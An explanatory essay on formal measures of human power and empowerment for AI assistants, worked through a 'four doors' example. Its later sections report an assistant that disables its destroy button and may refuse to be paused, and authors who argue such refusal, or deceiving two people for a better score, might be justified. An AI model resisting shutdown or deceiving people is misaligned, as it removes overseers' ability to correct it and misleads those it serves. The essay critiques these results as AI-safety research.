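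The chance of success that Mira acts on is called Vᵐ. The assistant makes a separate estimate, Vᵉ, of how often she would really reach the goal, based on what it expects other people to do and what it will do itself. Only Vᵉ enters the formula for her power:

individual power = log₂ Σ Vᵉ(g)^ζ, summed over all the goals g on the list

If the person can reach k different goals with certainty, her power is log₂ k bits. Her beliefs affect this measure only by changing what she does. If she wrongly thinks a route is closed, she won't take it, and the goals it leads to add less to her power. The measure is close to effective ability, calculated for every goal she might have.

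The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability counts. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes. The first can reach two goals with probability 1, and the second can reach four goals, each with probability 1/2. If ζ is 1, the sum is 2 for both. If ζ is 2, the sum is 2 for the first person but only 4 × (1/2)² = 1 for the second, so their power is 1 bit and 0 bits respectively. Any ζ above 1 shrinks small probabilities more than large ones, which gives the assistant a reason to reduce uncertainty.

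### Four doors

Suppose Mira is in a lobby with four doors that lead to four different rooms. She has four possible goals, each of which is to be in a different one of these rooms. The assistant has decided which door will lead where. It can label the doors, which commits it to that arrangement. Mira must choose one door and can't come back. She has no habits that get in the way, and she always takes a door that looks best to her. Let ζ be 2.

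If the assistant labels the doors, Mira reaches any room she wants, and her power is log₂(4 × 1²) = 2 bits. If it doesn't, it could still send her to the wrong room whichever door she picks, so on the model's pessimistic assumption she expects to fail. All the doors look equally bad, so she chooses at random and succeeds one time in four. Her power is then log₂(4 × (1/4)²) = −2 bits. The assistant could also skip the doors and take her straight to the library, which would guarantee one goal and rule out the others.

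| | Success Mira expects | Success she would have | Individual power | Capacity from actions to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled doors | 1 for every goal | 1 for every goal | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Unlabelled doors | 0 for every goal | 1/4 for every goal | −2 bits | 2 bits |
| Straight to the library | 1 for the library, 0 for the rest | 1 for the library, 0 for the rest | 0 bits | 0 bits |

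Mira's empowerment, which is the capacity, is 2 bits with or without labels, because the four doors lead to four different rooms either way. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to label the doors. This calculation holds the arrangement fixed, and based only on what Mira knows, the capacity of the unlabelled doors would be 0. If the formula used Mira's expectations instead of her real chances, the unlabelled doors would score minus infinity, although she does have some chance of getting what she wants.

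The bottom row is harder to accept, because Mira has 2 bits more power when the assistant takes her to the library than when she guesses, although her chance of success averaged over the four goals is one in four either way. Heitzig and Potham read 0 bits as a situation that neither the person nor chance controls, and negative power as one that chance controls. They favour ζ = 2 because it puts complete control by chance as far below zero as complete control by the person is above it. Even so, if Mira wanted any of the other three rooms, she would rather guess.

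### The formula as a consequence of axioms

A year later, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived the same formula from axioms about how power should behave. Write C for a person's chance of reaching a goal, discounted for delay. The derivation has four stages:

1. The names of the goals don't matter, a higher C always means more power, goals that are equally reachable in two situations don't affect which gives more power, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Power must then be an increasing function F of a sum of terms f(C), one for each goal.
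2. Shifting some of C from a goal she is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach increases her power. So f must curve upwards.
3. Delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. This forces f to be C^ζ, up to a constant factor, and the upward curve means that ζ is above 1.
4. If her life divides into two parts that don't affect each other, her powers in the two parts add up. So F must be a logarithm.

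The preference for reliability is now an explicit axiom, which makes it easier to dispute. If Mira can reach two rooms with probability 0.5 each, and the assistant changes this to 0.9 and 0.1, the sum of squares rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Under the axiom, this must count as a gain in power, even though her chance of reaching one of the rooms has fallen to 0.1.

The revised version also no longer specifies how people behave. It takes any model of what a person would do for each goal as an input, and the mixture of habit and limited rationality now appears only as an example in an appendix. Whoever supplies the model therefore decides how a person's beliefs affect her power.

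Heitzig and Potham now require every state to belong to at least one goal. Mira's present situation then always counts as one goal she has attained, so her power can't be negative. If being in the lobby is also a goal, and we ignore the discount for delay, the labelled doors give her log₂(1 + 4) = 2.32 bits, the library log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit and the unlabelled doors log₂(1 + 1/4) = 0.32 bits. The order is the same as before. The −2 bits figure holds only if she makes a single choice and her starting place belongs to no goal.

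### What an observer could learn about her goal

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) connects individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the number of bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If the doors have correct labels and Mira ends up in the library, the observer can tell that she wanted the library, so goal revelation is 2 bits. If she guesses, the observer learns nothing about what she wanted from where she ends up, so goal revelation is 0.

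They prove a chain of bounds:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information her actions carry ≤ empowerment

The person's goal affects the world only through her actions, so goal revelation can't exceed the information her actions carry. That information can't exceed her empowerment, which is the maximum over all ways of acting, including the way she actually acts.

The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that Mira wanted whatever she got. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, no two of which can both come about. The observer is then right at least 2^power / N of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the largest possible error rate e into a minimum amount of information:

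floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^power / N

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability e. If e is higher than the error rate of a random guess, the floor is 0. Suppose Mira reaches whichever of the four rooms she wants 90% of the time. With ζ = 2, her power is 1.70 bits, e is 0.19, and the observer must learn at least 1.0 of a possible 2 bits.

None of the bounds works in reverse, as the doors show if we add a case in which every label names the wrong room and Mira trusts the labels:

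| | Floor | Goal revelation | Information in her actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| No labels | 0 | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Wrong labels | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With wrong labels, Mira never gets into the room she wants, but an observer who knows how the labels are mixed up can still work out her goal from where she ends up. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same is true whenever someone rewires an interface so that each goal leads to another goal's outcome. In their example, a person with two possible goals succeeds 90% of the time before the rewiring and never afterwards, but goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would therefore rate the two interfaces equally, just as empowerment was the same for the robot when its two buttons were reversed.

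A person's empowerment can also be high because she can influence things that no goal on the list involves. In another example, a person has three moves and four possible goals, each to enter a particular room. The assistant can either open the rooms, or lock them and activate a board with seven switches. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each move, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms open, she can enter one of four rooms at one of three moments or stay out, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would lock the rooms. Adding switches and moves can make the difference as large as we like.

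Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 situations each to see how often the measures disagree in examples not designed to separate them. In every situation, a person had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and she always took the best action for the goal she had. The chain held in all 50,000 situations. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits.

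In 57.8% of environments, the situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation. The situation with the highest floor had the highest goal revelation in 41.8%, much better than the 2% expected by chance, and it was usually among the best few. But the test was easy, because every outcome was somebody's possible goal and nothing was miswired.

### More than one person

An assistant that protects one person's power may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27–56% of the computer-generated environments it tested. When the assistant was highly capable, the rate depended strongly on its objective.

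Heitzig and Potham's assistant instead looks after everyone's power, with most weight on the people who have least. The 2025 version scores a situation by −Σ 1/X, where X is 2 raised to each person's individual power, measured in bits. A final adjustment doesn't affect how situations are ranked. Two people with one bit each score −(1/2 + 1/2) = −1. If one of them loses that bit, their term becomes −1. The other person's term stays below zero however much power they gain, so the total stays below −1 and the assistant would never make this exchange.

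### When the assistant is wrong about her

All these figures depend on the assistant's model of the person. If the assistant labels Mira's doors in a language she can't read, but models her as able to read it, it will calculate 2 bits when she has −2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that their floor also holds for the real person only as far as the model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour, and lead the assistant into "wishful thinking". They call for independent researchers to look for such faults.

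Their one experiment couldn't reveal this problem. A robot in a small simulated building had to help a person behind a locked door, without knowing which square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. But the person was simulated too, so the test is little evidence of how the robot would cope with a real person who behaves in ways it doesn't expect.

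The model also determines how much choice the assistant gives people. Suppose each item on a menu serves a different goal, and Mira sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number of items is about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 items, which give her 2.4 bits. A menu of 100 items would give her only 1.5 bits because she would usually choose badly, although by the usual count it offers far more freedom. But if the assistant underestimated her and assumed β was 1, it would offer her two items.

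The assistant will also ask Mira to confirm orders. Suppose she gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Asking once for confirmation raises her discounted chance of success from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time doesn't improve it. Heitzig and Potham argue that the assistant must eventually stop asking and obey, even though carrying out an irreversible order ends her power to choose, because if it never obeyed, she couldn't reach the goal at all.

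The analysis of off switches is more troubling. A robot can enable or disable a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it. In most cases it disables the destroy button, since being destroyed would permanently end its help. Whether it leaves the pause button working depends on how often it expects the person to press it. In one simulation, where the robot's help raised the person's baseline power from 90 to 100, it kept the pause button only if it expected her to press it less than about one time in eleven. So a person who distrusts the robot and is likely to pause it often may lose the pause button.

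Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant might sometimes refuse to be paused, but say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, since the assistant would refuse only when refusing increases people's power overall. This reply assumes that the assistant has measured people's power correctly. If it has overestimated how much it helps, people would need the pause button to correct it.

Records of what happens to real people offer a partial check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor on goal revelation from how often people reach the goal they are pursuing, P, and how many of the N goals on the list come about on average, K:

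goal revelation ≥ P × log₂(P / q) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P) / (1 − q)), where q = K / N

If people reach the goal they are pursuing 90% of the time, and on average one of four goals comes about, q is 0.25 and the floor is 1.37 bits. Calculating the floor requires a record of what each person was trying to do, but not a model of how people behave. The success rate P also has to be checked separately, because the floor is above 0 even if nobody ever gets what they want.

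Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using this figure to monitor a system but not to train it, because a system rewarded for a good measurement may corrupt the measurement. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly suggests that formal measures of power could help us track whether people are losing it, but may not be suitable targets for an AI agent.

### Which goals are on the list

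The list of goals can matter as much as the model of the person. Suppose the assistant can keep open either Mira's door to the library or her doors to the other three rooms, and all the doors are correctly labeled. If the list has one goal for each room, the library gives her 0 bits and the other three rooms give her log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the assistant will close the library. If the list instead has a separate goal for sitting at each of the library's ten desks, the library gives her log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and the assistant will close the other rooms. Economists who rank menus by size face the same difficulty when deciding whether a red car and a blue car count as separate options.

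Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list may divide some goals more finely than others, and that someone could manipulate it. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. The result then depends on how finely the assistant's model of the world distinguishes states, so including ten library desks in the model still skews the result towards the library. In their 2025 version, they rejected a similar idea, using single final states as goals, partly because the list would work poorly when someone refined the model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot might itself exploit the choice of list, and they leave the remedy to a companion paper.

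Another possibility is to weight each goal by how likely people are to have it. The ten desks would then count for little if hardly anyone cares which desk they sit at. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a compromise between their approach and assistants that learn what people want. But it requires the assistant to have beliefs about people's actual goals, which the original proposal was meant to avoid.

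### Changing Mira instead of the doors

Individual power depends on how a person acts, so an assistant can raise it by changing her behavior. Suppose that half the time Mira walks through the garden door out of habit, whatever she wants, and otherwise takes the door to her goal. She always reaches the garden when that is her goal, but reaches each of the other three rooms only half the time when she wants to. Her power is log₂(1 + 3 × 0.5²) = 0.81 bits. If the assistant trains her out of the habit, her power rises to 2 bits, even though the doors haven't changed.

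If Mira keeps ending up in the garden by mistake, she may be grateful. But she may also be fond of the habit, and the formula doesn't count that. Heitzig and Potham want the assistant to have some incentive of this kind. They hope it will teach people useful skills and help them think and cooperate better. But teaching and conditioning can have the same effect on the formula's result, so something outside the formula would have to rule out the methods Mira would object to.

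The assistant can also gain by deceiving people. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two people, who each have one goal and must either cooperate or defect. Their chances of success are as follows:

| | Chance for the first person | Chance for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

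Each does best by doing the opposite of the other. If they predict each other correctly, one cooperates and the other defects, and with ζ = 2 the assistant's score is −(1 + 9) = −10. But if the assistant convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate and the score rises to −(16/9 + 16/9) ≈ −3.6. Each then has a 3/4 chance of success but believes the chance is only 1/3.

Heitzig and Potham say that the better result might justify the deception. They also suggest discouraging it by subtracting a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about one another and what the assistant expects them to do. This would give the assistant a reason to tell people what it knows about how others will behave. It would also make true beliefs valuable in themselves, while the original formula counts them only if they help people succeed. But the penalty covers only beliefs about other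 people, so the assistant could still mislead Mira about herself whenever this made her more effective.
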